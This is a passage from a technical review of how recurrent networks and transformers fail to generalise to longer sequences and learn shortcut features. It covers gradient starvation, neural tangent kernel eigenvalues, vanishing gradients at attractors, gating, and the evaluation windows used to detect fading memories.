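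The one-layer recurrent network's accuracy falls too quickly to be explained by a small, fixed chance of error at each swap. If its 90.6% came from independent errors over about 15 swaps, it would get each swap right 99.3% of the time and would still score about 82% after 30. It scored 4.6% on sequences of 20 to 40 swaps, so something in the computation must get worse as the sequence gets longer.

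The form of the input mattered as much as recurrence. In the successful networks, a single symbol stood for each swap and nothing marked its position. Adding standard position markers cut the one-layer network's score on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18.0%. Spelling out each swap in several words, with position markers, cut it to 0.3%. All three versions scored 100% within the training range.

One reason ordinary transformers struggle may be that they learn a separate solution for each length. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured this by comparing amounts of training data. If N(n) is the smallest number of examples that teaches a network sequences of length n, and N(joint) is the number that teaches it all lengths up to L together, their sharing factor is

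κ = [N(2) + N(3) + … + N(L)] / N(joint)

A network that uses one mechanism for every length should need less data for the joint task than for all the separate tasks combined, so κ should be well above 1. If κ is near 1, learning one length doesn't help with another, and if it is below 1, learning one length interferes with learning another.

On addition modulo 5, transformers had a κ of about 1 or less in every format. It was only 0.28 when they wrote out the running totals after reading the whole sequence, although they needed the least data in that format. Recurrent networks had a κ far above 1 both when they gave each running total as the corresponding number arrived and when they gave only the final total. In these experiments, high sharing went together with success on longer sequences.

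The advantage of recurrent networks depended on the format, though. When they had to list all the running totals after the input, their κ fell to about 1 and they failed on longer sequences too. Ebrahimi and colleagues think the networks could not remember the whole input well enough to go back over it.

### States that training never reached

Recurrent language models can process text of any length in principle, but some become much worse once a text exceeds the length used in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, traced this to the states the models reach. In the models they studied, the state h and output y follow

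h(t) = A(t)h(t−1) + B(t)x(t)

y(t) = C(t)ᵀh(t)

where x is the input and A, B and C are matrices that may depend on it. Training normally starts every text from a state of zero and stops after a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), often 2,048. The model never has to produce a good output from the states that arise later.

Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Measuring it at each position shows where performance breaks down, whereas an average over a whole text mixes early and late positions. In several models, perplexity measured this way rose steeply after the training length. In one small version of the Mamba-2 model, the spread of values in the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048.

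The failing models still depended on the beginning of a long text, so forgetting was not the problem. When Buitrago Ruiz and Gu removed the earliest tokens, these models' predictions changed a great deal, although such distant tokens should hardly matter. Longer training made the problem worse. One model handled long texts well early in training and began to fail only later, so a researcher who stopped sooner would have missed the fault.

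If unfamiliar states are the cause, starting some training texts from more realistic states should help. The researchers tried four kinds of starting state on three sizes of Mamba-2, with 100 extra training steps, about 0.02% of the original training.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | slightly better | still fails | still fails |
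| Noise matched to real final states | much better | much better | still fails |
| Final state from another text | works | works | works |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | works | works | works |

A method counts as working here if perplexity stayed low up to about 32,000 tokens. With 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, the third method kept it low up to 128,000. The models did better the closer their starting states were to real ones, which supports the explanation. The third method joins unrelated texts, so its success shows that the model didn't need to train on long documents to handle them.

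Recurrent transformers may fail for a similar reason. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports a network that solved 100% of its 64 test problems at length 12, 70.3% at length 20 and 1.6% at length 30.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* moved internal states between runs on short and long inputs and found that longer inputs degraded the state in which the network built up its answer. A recurrent design is not enough by itself, because the training task has to make later losses depend on earlier states, as *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) also argues.

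Low perplexity late in a text doesn't prove that a model remembers the beginning. A model that ignored everything except the last 2,048 tokens could keep its perplexity low in any late window, because it would never use more context than it saw in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore added tasks that require information from much earlier in the text, such as finding a five-digit number hidden in filler. After training on examples of 2,048 tokens that started from matched noise, the 780-million-parameter model found the number every time in texts of 256,000 tokens.

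Exact copying improved less. Small models trained from scratch on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens had to copy sequences of 300. Starting the models from the final states of other sequences raised the proportion of characters they copied correctly from 0.27 to 0.47.

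## Why training favours shortcuts

A network can learn a shortcut for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The loss may give the shortcut and the intended mechanism the same score, or training may reach the shortcut sooner, after which little pushes the network to change. The remedies differ because a better training procedure can change which of two equally good solutions a network finds, but only a different loss or different data can make one of them score worse.

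*On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (2022) contains a clean case of indifference. A linear recurrent network has to multiply its current input by a fixed number, w\*, and ignore every earlier input. If B, A and C are the input, recurrent and output weights, an input affects the output j steps later by a factor of CAʲB. The network is therefore right on sequences of every length if and only if

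CB = w\*, and CAʲB = 0 for every j ≥ 1

A training sequence of length k contains no input more than k − 1 steps old, so the loss depends on the second condition only up to j = k − 1, however many sequences there are. For example, if each input moves from unit 1 to unit 2 to unit 3, one step at a time, and the output is read from units 1 and 3, the network wrongly repeats every input two steps late. It still makes no errors on sequences of length 2, because they end before the first repeat.

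In memory networks, short windows also keep the training loss from distinguishing a shortcut from the alternative. This makes the shortcut possible, but why networks learn it so often depends on what gradient descent learns first and on how much error remains afterwards.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The two are hard to vary independently in photographs, so the researchers built artificial data.

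Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number is drawn from a bell curve centred on +μ for one label and −μ for the other, so its sign can be used to guess the label. The value of μ sets the feature's predictivity, which is how often this guess is right: 90% of the time when μ is 1.28 and 85% when it is 1.04. The researchers multiplied each number by an amplification factor, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-number input, and added the two resulting vectors. Amplification makes a feature larger but no more informative. In other experiments, they made a feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network.

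The networks were trained on 3,200 examples and tested on 900 combinations of two features, the shortcut and the core feature. A network's reliance on the shortcut is how much more closely its answers follow the sign of the shortcut than the sign of the core feature. Even the best possible classifier uses the shortcut a little, because it carries real information, so the *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that classifier's.

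When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one setting that produced a bias, the core feature had a predictivity of 90%, while the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and was amplified 64 times as much. The best classifier for these data gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut and is right 90.7% of the time. A network that used only the shortcut would be nearly six percentage points less accurate, so accuracy can't explain the bias. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

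Gradient descent learns a feature faster when its input is amplified. Suppose the output is w₁a₁z₁ + w₂a₂z₂, where the z's are the features, the a's their amplifications and the w's the weights. The gradient for w₁ is proportional to a₁, and any change in w₁ is multiplied by a₁ again in the output. The feature's contribution therefore grows at a rate proportional to a₁², so an amplification of 64 makes it grow 4,096 times as fast as an amplification of 1.

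The strength of a feature's link to the target also affects the speed. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) derives this for networks with several linear layers. If s is the strength of the relationship in the data and u is how much of it the network has learned, a network with one hidden layer and small, balanced starting weights follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

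Learning starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off at u = s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so a relationship four times as strong takes about a quarter of the time.

A head start should have little effect on a linear classifier that trains for long enough on these data. There is only one best linear rule, and amplifying a feature 64 times just makes its best weight 64 times smaller. A nonlinear network can bend its decision boundary around the examples that the shortcut gets wrong, so less error remains to make it learn the core feature. This is probably part of why nonlinear networks have a larger bias.

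Hermann and colleagues also give a mathematical account, based on the *neural tangent kernel*. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In an extremely wide network it hardly changes during training, so researchers can calculate what the network will learn. The proof asks how sensitive the learned function is to each feature's amplification. For a linear network, the sensitivities to the two features are equal whatever their amplifications. For a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the difference between them has the sign of

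a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

The model therefore relies more on the feature with the larger product of a and μ. If the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and the core feature 90%, the shortcut would need only 1.24 times the core feature's amplification for the model to favour it.

The proof covers two-layer networks of unlimited width, assumes that the examples of each class lie close together, and replaces the true ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The sensitivities first differ only in the ninth derivative, so the result gives the direction of the bias but little idea of its size. The paper's description of shortcut bias as an "inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures" is stronger than this proof can support, though the experiments are consistent with it.

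In images, increasing the number of pixels a feature covers has a similar effect to amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better. On photographs of birds against land or water, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy for land birds shown against water and water birds shown against land. This preference for larger features may partly explain why classifiers use backgrounds and textures, which often cover more of a picture than the object's outline does.

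### Gradient starvation

Availability affects which feature a network learns first, but it doesn't explain why the network may never learn the other one properly. One explanation is *gradient starvation*. Once an easy feature fits the training examples, little error remains, so the gradient for learning a harder feature is small.

The numbers are easy to work out for a task with two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss. If m is the network's output multiplied by the correct label, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the strength of the training signal from that example is

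1 / (1 + eᵐ)

At the start, m is about 0 and the signal is 0.5. If the easy feature alone raises m to 5, the signal falls to 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. The signal for a harder feature in the same example weakens just as much, even if the network has not begun to use that feature.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which the features differ only in frequency. Every example of one class contains a first feature, and some also contain a second. Both features are reliable, because neither occurs in the other class. Yet the trained network is not confident about an example that contains only the second feature. During training, the second feature always appeared alongside the first, and the network had already learned to classify those examples using the first, which left little gradient for learning the second.

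In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) show that a small change in the data can make a network learn a shortcut. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal position alone separated the classes by a small margin. The new boundary depended only on the horizontal position and ran very close to the data. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

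Their formal definition compares trained networks. If s₁ is the strength of feature 1 in the data and z₂\* is the trained network's response to feature 2, then feature 1 starves feature 2 when

dz₂\* / d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening one feature can reduce a network's use of another. This has been proved for the case where the first feature is the stronger and the two are slightly coupled through the training examples. The proof assumes an extremely wide network, two classes, two features, and cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" here mixes predictivity with availability, so the theorem can't show which of these properties reduces the use of the other feature.

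Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, (λ/2)‖ŷ‖². With cross-entropy loss alone, a network can keep reducing the loss by using the easy feature to make increasingly confident predictions. The output penalty discourages this extra confidence. In their theory, it also uncouples the features, and in the experiment with the shifted points, it restored a curved boundary with a wider margin.

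Chen and colleagues took a different approach to a similar problem. They put a 40-fold weight on the first prediction of a number sequence, which enlarged the error left by the shortcut. But starvation isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the easy feature remains reliable after training.

### Large eigenvalues of the kernel

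Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that controlling confidence is not enough. They split a network's output into the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel, which are patterns that an infinitely wide network learns independently of one another. With a squared-error loss, the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to

e^(−ηλt)

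where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. Patterns with large eigenvalues are learned first.

In their data, the examples form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. Suppose that cluster k contains a share πₖ of the data, that the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions at a distance of 1 from the origin, and that v is the average variance within clusters in any one direction. For a linear network, the eigenvalue for cluster k is v + πₖ, and the size of its weight in the finished network is

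πₖ / (v + πₖ)

Suppose one cluster has 90% of the data and another has 10%. If v, the spread within clusters, is 0.001, the network learns the common cluster about nine times as fast, but the two end up with almost equal weights. If v is 0.1, the network learns the common cluster only five times as fast, but that cluster ends up with 1.8 times the weight. The spread therefore determines whether faster learning of the common cluster leads to a lasting preference for it.

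This helps explain why Hermann and colleagues found no bias in linear networks, while Lim and colleagues did. Hermann's proof assumes very little spread, and in that case Lim's formula also gives nearly equal weights. The papers also differ in that one makes the shortcut larger and the other makes it more common.

The lasting preference comes from the training data and the loss more than from the learning process. The final weights are the best linear solution for the training data, so any procedure that fully minimised the squared error would reach them. Because the loss itself favours relying on the common clusters, the case is closer to what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. Changing the data or the loss is therefore a more natural remedy than changing the optimiser.

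Lim and colleagues use the same result to argue against an earlier explanation, which blamed the tendency of cross-entropy training to maximise margins. Spectral decoupling adds a penalty that controls the margins, but as the penalty becomes infinitely strong, the relative weights approach those of a network trained on squared error, which still favour the shortcut. If the original loss is squared error, the penalty doesn't move the decision boundary at all. Large margins therefore can't be the only cause, though spectral decoupling may still help at the moderate strengths people would use.

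The theory assumes a linear network and bell-shaped clusters, and the result about speed also assumes unlimited width. The researchers tested the idea on a pretrained ResNet-18 with photographs of birds and of faces. They measured the availability of a set of labels by how well they lined up with the kernel's leading patterns, and the shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which makes a good match less surprising. They also note that eigenvalues are an imperfect way to predict shortcuts, because moving a cluster further from the origin raises its eigenvalue but can lower its weight in the trained network.

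### Full batches and mini-batches

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* attributes more of shortcut learning to the optimiser. According to the paper, gradient descent favours shortcuts when it calculates each step from all the training examples (full-batch), and core features when it uses a small random group of them (mini-batch).

The analysis treats each training example as a player in a game with two strategies. The example's gradient can mainly train either a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut. The payoff is the reduction in the example's own loss, which depends on the other examples' strategies because all the examples update the same network. The strategy with the higher payoff becomes more common, and a few examples switch strategies at random.

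The paper's formulas give these payoffs if the network has already learned a good deal of the shortcut and none of the core feature (w₂ = 0.4, w₁ = 0 and γ = 0.5 in its notation):

| | Others follow the core feature | Others follow the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Example follows the core feature | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Example follows the shortcut | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Every example would get its highest payoff if all of them followed the core feature. With full batches, though, each example's payoff depends on the average over the whole training set, and the core strategy gives a higher payoff than the shortcut only once more than 57% of the examples follow it. Random switching can move the group in either direction, but leaving the core outcome takes fewer switches than leaving the shortcut outcome, so in the long run the group spends nearly all its time on the shortcut.

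Mini-batches give the core strategy a way to spread because each payoff depends on a small group of examples. A few examples that follow the core feature may land in the same batch, where they get the higher payoff even though most of the training set follows the shortcut.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The core and shortcut parts of the network must already exist and be separate, with one feature of each kind. The two strategies must pull the weights in perpendicular directions with equal force. The theorems apply in the limit where training time goes to infinity and the rate of switching between strategies goes to zero, so they don't show how long the change takes. The mini-batch result also requires the core feature to have the higher payoff when all players use it, which tends to be true only after the network has partly used up what it can gain from the shortcut.

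The researchers tested the prediction on handwritten digits in two colours, where the colour matched the label 90% of the time. In the fully trained networks, the examples' gradients separated mainly by colour after full-batch training and by digit after training with batches of 128. Test accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with mini-batches. The gradients are better evidence than this small difference in accuracy, because colour is still a helpful cue on an ordinary test. Accuracy on digits with the wrong colour would be better evidence than either.

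A further test gave some support to the assumption of separate parts. The researchers retrained only the network's last layer, once to name the digit group and once to name the colour, with a penalty for using many neurons. The digit task used three of the 32 neurons, and the colour task used a different neuron. This shows separation in only one layer of one small network, and the theory requires more than that.

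The kernel and game-theoretic accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lim's linear network has a single best solution, so batch size can't change where successful training ends. In a flexible network, many solutions fit the training data, and randomness in the training steps can affect which one the network reaches. Mini-batches still aren't enough to prevent shortcuts, because nearly all large networks train on them and learn shortcuts anyway.

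### Vanishing gradients at attractors

These accounts concern features that are present in the input at the same time. A memory network has a further difficulty, because the loss at the end of a trial has to influence how the network treats a much earlier input. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, proved that holding a memory robustly makes this influence fade.

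They wanted a network to store information for any length of time, resist noise, and be trainable by gradient descent. To adjust an early input or the weights that process it, gradient descent has to know how much a small change in the early state would alter the late one. For a single unit with x(t+1) = f(x(t)), the chain rule gives this as a product of slopes:

dx(T)/dx(0) = f′(x(0)) × f′(x(1)) × … × f′(x(T−1))

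In the opening example, unit A keeps 95% of its activity at each step, so its slope is always 0.95. Unit B follows x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)) and rests at about 0.9575, where its slope is 2(1 − 0.9575²), or about 0.17.

| | Slope at each step | Gradient factor over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A (fades) | 0.95 | 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13 |
| Unit B (holds the memory) | 0.17 | 0.17⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁻³¹ |

The unit with the lasting memory therefore gives gradient descent almost no information about the event that set its state. Its slope of 0.17 means that each step removes 83% of any small disturbance. This helps the unit recover from noise, but the small change that gradient descent needs to trace shrinks just as quickly.

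Bengio and colleagues prove that, in a recurrent network with any number of units, if the state stays close enough to a hyperbolic attractor, the derivative of the current state with respect to an earlier one goes to zero as the time between them grows. Near a hyperbolic attractor, small disturbances shrink in every direction. The gradient for a recurrent weight is a sum of terms from all earlier steps, so recent terms dominate it and gradient descent responds mainly to short-term relationships.

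Training deadlocks when one part of a network detects an event and another part has to store it. Until the memory works, the event has almost no influence on the output, so the detector receives almost no training signal. Once the memory works, its stability removes the signal.

In one experiment, a single tanh unit had to end each trial near 0.8 or −0.8, depending on its inputs in the first three steps. The remaining inputs were random noise. Gradient descent could adjust both the first three inputs and the unit's recurrent weight. On 20-step trials, it rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or the starting weight was small. In another experiment, the weight started at 1.25, large enough to create two attractors, and gradient descent had to learn only the inputs. Success still became very rare as the trials grew longer.

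### What the derivation leaves open

Vanishing gradients don't by themselves push a network towards a fading response. Suppose we replace unit A's weight of 0.95 with an adjustable weight w, so that its activity at step 40 is w⁴⁰. The derivative with respect to w is 40w³⁹, or 5.4 when w is 0.95. A loss with a target activity of 1 at step 40 would therefore push w strongly upwards, towards a longer memory. At unit B's resting state the corresponding derivative is about 0.1, and 83% of it comes from the last step. The difficulty lies in learning which early event to store and how. Training more likely favours a brief burst because the window requires nothing longer, as with an indifferent loss.

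The derivation does not cover networks trained by local Hebbian-style rules, which do not send derivatives back through time and so have no gradient that could vanish in this way. If Brownell's counting networks learned by such a rule, the 1994 result can't support the claim that shortcuts are their "default outcome".

Continuous attractors are another exception. The slope is 1 along a line or ring of resting states, so both training signals and noise in that direction last as long as the memory does.

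Bengio and colleagues concluded that gradient descent becomes less efficient as delays grow, but not that it must fail. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) supports this conclusion. It analyses how gradient descent trains a linear network to keep a running total, and finds that training can produce a lasting memory. In one regime, the input, recurrent and output weights first align with each other and then grow until the memory lasts long enough. In another, the network combines the timescales set by its random starting weights. If those timescales are all finite, the combination can approximate a running total only for a limited period, so the second regime seems more likely to produce shortcuts.

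Long memories are hard to learn even when gradients don't vanish. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) examines a unit that multiplies its state by λ and adds the new input. With a constant input of 1, the state settles at 1/(1 − λ), and its sensitivity to λ is 1/(1 − λ)². Raising λ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the memory five times as long and the state 25 times as sensitive to λ. A training step that is safe for a short memory can therefore be far too large for a long one.

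Memory can also raise the loss directly. A unit that retains a useful input also retains the irrelevant ones around it, and their remains disturb the output. *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) gives the cost for a recurrent weight b as the sum, over all pairs of steps i and j, of

b^(T−i) Cᵢⱼ b^(T−j)

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the inputs at the two steps. With b = 0.95 and 40 steps, the sum is about 10 if the inputs are unrelated and about 304 if they are perfectly correlated. On slowly changing inputs, training may therefore favour a short memory even when the gradient from the distant past is strong enough to use.

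### Gates, data and short examples

Early remedies shortened the path of the training signal. In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, El Hihi and Bengio added units that work on slower timescales, so that information from a distant event passes through fewer transformations. Adding more timescales reduced the error in their tests on sequences of up to 100 steps.

Gated networks became the more common solution. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the new state is

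h(t) = z(t) h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) h̃(t)

where h̃ is a proposed new state and the gate z lies between 0 and 1. When z is close to 1, the unit copies its old state. Ignoring any effect of the state on the gate and the proposal, a gate of 0.99 leaves a gradient factor of 0.67 after 40 steps. LSTMs use a similar mechanism.

But *The RNN Homunculus* (Fan, Manolache and van Gemert, 2026) points out that a network has to learn when to open and close its gates. The training signal for an early gate has to travel back through all the later steps. If the gates start at 0.5, the same calculation gives a factor of about 10⁻¹² over 40 steps. Gates can preserve a gradient once they have the right values, but the network may need that gradient to find those values.

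Fan and colleagues tested this with sequences in which only the first and last symbols are informative. Both informative symbols come from one of two groups, and the network has to name the group and decide whether the two symbols are the same. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. A network that uses only the last symbol can identify the group but has to guess whether the symbols match, which gives 50% accuracy.

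When every training example had this form, the accuracy of GRUs and LSTMs fell to about 50% on long sequences, which is what a network would score using only the last symbol. The researchers then changed 20% of the training examples so that both informative symbols appeared within the last ten positions. Accuracy on the long-range test stayed at about 90% or more across the lengths tested. Each setting used 25 runs. Recurrent networks without gates stayed near 50% on long sequences even with the changed examples and more than twice as many units, so these examples seem to help by training the gates.

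Learning in the gates partly transferred to other symbols. When only one group of symbols had short examples, accuracy also rose for the other group, though by less than when both groups had short examples. With short examples in the training data, the gated networks matched or outperformed two newer designs, Mamba and xLSTM.

Simply collecting more long examples is a less promising solution. Livi (2026), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, estimates how much data a network needs before the training signal from a distant event stands out from noise. If f(ℓ) is the strength of the signal from ℓ steps back, the number of sequences needed grows roughly as

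f(ℓ)^(−κ)

where κ is 2 for ordinary noise and larger when extreme fluctuations are common. If the signal keeps 95% of its strength per step, a relationship over 40 steps needs about 60 times as much data as one with no delay. With κ at 3, it needs about 470 times as much. Doubling the data extends the reach by only about seven steps under ordinary noise, whereas halving the rate of decay doubles it. Livi's experiments with several gated networks and optimisers agreed with the general pattern.

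Bengio and colleagues had already reported in 1994 that training on short sequences first quickly brought the weights into the right region on two of their tasks. They added that many problems have no short version. Fan's examples worked because the same rule applied at both distances and 80% of the training data still required the long memory. With short examples alone, a response that faded after ten steps would have been enough.

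## What each evaluation window can rule out

Designers can look for a fading response by scoring a later part of the trial, letting the trial run on, or disturbing the activity. Each test catches some unwanted solutions and accepts others. The one-pulse task from the first section is simple enough to work out which. The network gets a pulse of size 1 at step 0 and no input after that, and it passes a window if its mean output there is above 0.1. Five solutions stand in for the kinds of activity in the earlier cases:

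- Decaying pulse: a unit keeps 95% of its activity at each step.
- Timed sequence: in a chain of 120 units, each unit hands all its activity to the next one at every step. The output adds up the last 30 units, so it is 1 from step 91 to step 120 and 0 at all other times.
- Slow drift: a unit keeps 99.95% of its activity at each step.
- Limit cycle: the activity goes round a loop, and the output is 0 for 60 steps, 1 for the next 60, and so on.
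- Attractor: a unit follows x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)) and settles near 0.96.

The random late windows in the table last ten steps and start anywhere from step 41 to step 111. A solution has to pass all of them. The disturbance removes a tenth of the activity at step 20, and a solution passes if its output soon comes within 1% of what it would have been without the disturbance. A question mark means that a similar solution, or a slightly different version of the test, can give the opposite result.

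| Solution | Short window (1–40) | Longer horizon, averaged (1–120) | Onset exclusion (9–120) | Fixed late window (91–120) | Late windows at random times | Free run past the trained length (121–150) | Small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying pulse | pass | pass? | pass? | fail | fail | fail | fail? |
| Timed sequence | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail? | fail | fail? |
| Slow drift | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass? | fail? |
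| Limit cycle | fail? | pass | pass | pass? | fail? | fail? | pass? |
| Attractor | pass? | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass? |

The decaying pulse passes the averaged windows only narrowly, so those results are doubtful. A unit that keeps 92% of its activity at each step, instead of 95%, has a mean of 0.096 over steps 1–120 and fails. With onset exclusion, the original unit would fail if the window left out three more steps.

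### A sequence that arrives on time

The chain does best in the window that contains the decaying pulse. Its mean output is 0 over steps 1–40, 1 over steps 91–120, and 0 over steps 121–150. A designer who scored only the fixed late window would give it full marks, even though its output drops to zero permanently one step after that window ends. It also passes both averaged windows, with means of 0.25 and 0.27, although its output is zero for the first 90 steps.

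Moving the late window at random exposes this chain, which passes in only 29 of the 71 possible windows. But if designers also train with random windows, the network can easily adapt by summing all 120 units in its output instead of the last 30. The output is then 1 at every step of the trial, even though no unit is active for more than one step, so testing in any window inside the trial no longer distinguishes it from a lasting memory. Some of the after-go networks of Stroud and colleagues may have coped with variable delays this way, without forming attractors.

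The free run exposes both versions at step 121. A pure chain runs out after as many steps as it has units, so any longer free run will expose it. Slower units can make a sequence last longer, as in the earlier example, where 21 leaky units produced output past step 160.

### Drift too slow for any window

The unit that keeps 99.95% of its activity at each step still has an activity of 0.94 at step 120. It drops below 0.1 only after about 4,600 steps, so a free run to step 150, or even 1,500, would be too short to show that drop.

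No finite window can prove that a state persists, because a unit that fades slowly enough will still pass at the final step. If the designers lengthen the free run and check the activity at step 10,000, a unit that keeps 99.98% of its activity at each step still has 0.135 left and passes. For any final step T, a fading unit passes if the fraction it keeps at each step is above 0.1^(1/T), which is always less than 1.

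A precise measurement can detect the drift much sooner. Between steps 91 and 120, the 99.95% unit falls from 0.956 to 0.942, which is clearly a decline if there is no noise. But this doesn't show how long the memory will last, because the rate may change. The activity could level off at a slightly lower attractor, or the decline could speed up, as in the slow-point model of Dinc and colleagues.

Many designers don't need a memory that lasts forever. If the longest delay in use is 500 steps, a unit that still holds 0.78 at that point is good enough. A free run can establish whether the memory lasts at least 500 steps, which is often all the designer needs to know.

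### Loops and slow starts

For a limit cycle, the result depends mostly on when the window falls. The loop in the table has its output off for the short window and on for the late one, and both results would reverse if it started half a turn further along. It fails the free run because its output is off from step 121 to step 150, but the output is on again in steps 181–210. A better test than checking any single later window is to follow the activity after the trial and see whether it repeats, as it did in the limit-cycle networks of Kurtkaya and colleagues.

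Random windows expose the loop in the table only some of the time. The loop passes 59 of the 71 windows, so its score averaged over trials would be 83%, which looks like the score of a decent memory with occasional errors. A slower loop whose output stayed on until step 120 would pass every window in the trial.

A network that uses attractors can fail a test in an early window because it may take time to reach them. The just-in-time networks of Stroud and colleagues ended up in attractors, but a decoder trained late in the delay was near chance during the cue. A short window would have wrongly ruled out attractors in these networks.

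### Disturbing the activity

Disturbing a unit can reveal slow drift without a long wait. When the attractor unit loses a tenth of its activity, it returns to within 1% of its undisturbed level after two steps. After the same loss, the slowly drifting unit stays 10% below its undisturbed course for as long as it is observed, because nothing in the unit pulls its activity back to a particular level. The lack of this pull is apparent at step 25 as well as at step 4,600.

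Whether the decaying pulse seems to recover depends on how the experimenters measure recovery. If they look only at the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs, it seems to recover, because both runs are heading for zero and the gap shrinks by 5% a step. The pulse does return to an attractor, but that attractor is zero activity. Dividing the gap by the remaining activity avoids mistaking this decay for recovery, since the ratio stays at 10%.

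Failing the test doesn't prove that a memory fades either. Without noise, a unit that follows x(t+1) = x(t) keeps its activity forever, but after a disturbance it keeps the disturbed value. Continuous attractors behave like this along their line or ring of resting states. A failed test is therefore compatible with either slow drift or a continuous attractor, and of the options in the table, only a long free run could distinguish them.

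In a large network, the direction of the disturbance matters too. Suppose one direction in a 100-unit network carries a slowly drifting memory, and activity in the other 99 directions shrinks by half at every step. A random disturbance has on average only 1% of its squared size in the memory direction. After ten steps the other 99% has almost vanished, so the network seems to have an attractor. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by disturbing the activity along the direction that separates one stored item from another.

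Sequences can also pass. In the chain above, a pulse that loses a tenth of its size stays that much smaller until the end. If each unit instead switches fully on whenever the unit before it is above 0.5, the next unit restores the pulse to full size. The activity then withstands small disturbances but still ends at step 120. A limit cycle similarly recovers its size but not its timing, so after a push along the loop, the output switches too early or too late every time.

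Finally, a disturbance can be too large. The attractor unit has a second resting state at −0.96. Subtracting 0.9 from its activity leaves it just above zero, and it recovers, but subtracting 1 sends it permanently to the wrong state. The larger disturbance pushes the unit out of the attractor's basin, so its failure to recover isn't evidence that there is no attractor.

### Where the habit of dropping early steps comes from

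Onset exclusion began outside the study of shortcut learning. When engineers simulate a queue to find its average length, they often start with it empty, so the early part of the run has unusually few customers and biases the average downward. Awad and Glynn (2006), in *On an Initial Transient Deletion Rule with Rigorous Theoretical Support*, trace simple rules for deleting this "initial transient" back to 1963.

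One rule picks a random moment in the run, notes the state at that moment, and deletes everything before the run first reached that state. For a run of length t, this reduces the bias from order 1/t to order 1/t². In a single long run the benefit is small, because random error is much larger than the bias. The rule is more useful as a warning. If the queue starts too long to empty before the run ends, the rule deletes most of the run, which strongly suggests that the run was too short.

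Hoad, Robinson and Davies, in *Automating Warm-up Length Estimation*, found 44 methods for choosing how much to delete, and after testing a shortlist they recommended one called MSER-5. With n values Y₁ to Yₙ, the underlying rule deletes the first d values, where d minimises

(1/(n − d)²) × Σ (Yᵢ − Ȳ)²

The sum runs over the values that remain, and Ȳ is their mean. Deleting unusual early values reduces the sum, but deleting too much makes n − d small and raises the result. MSER-5 applies the same calculation to averages of five values at a time. Hoad and colleagues reject any cut-off in the second half of the run and collect more data instead.

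On a decaying pulse, this rule would behave very differently from Brownell's fixed exclusion of eight steps. Without noise, each deletion brings the remaining values closer together, so the rule keeps deleting until almost nothing is left, and the cut-off falls in the rejected half. It would do the same to the slow drift. But noise with a standard deviation of about 0.04 would be enough to hide a drift of 0.05% per step over 120 steps, and the formula would then usually give little reason to delete anything.

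Warm-up deletion is meant to measure a system's steady state without bias, assuming it has one. Designers of a memory network want to find out whether a suitable steady state exists. Dropping the first few steps of a trial doesn't answer that, and if the remaining steps are a slower part of the same decay, their average can look better than it should.

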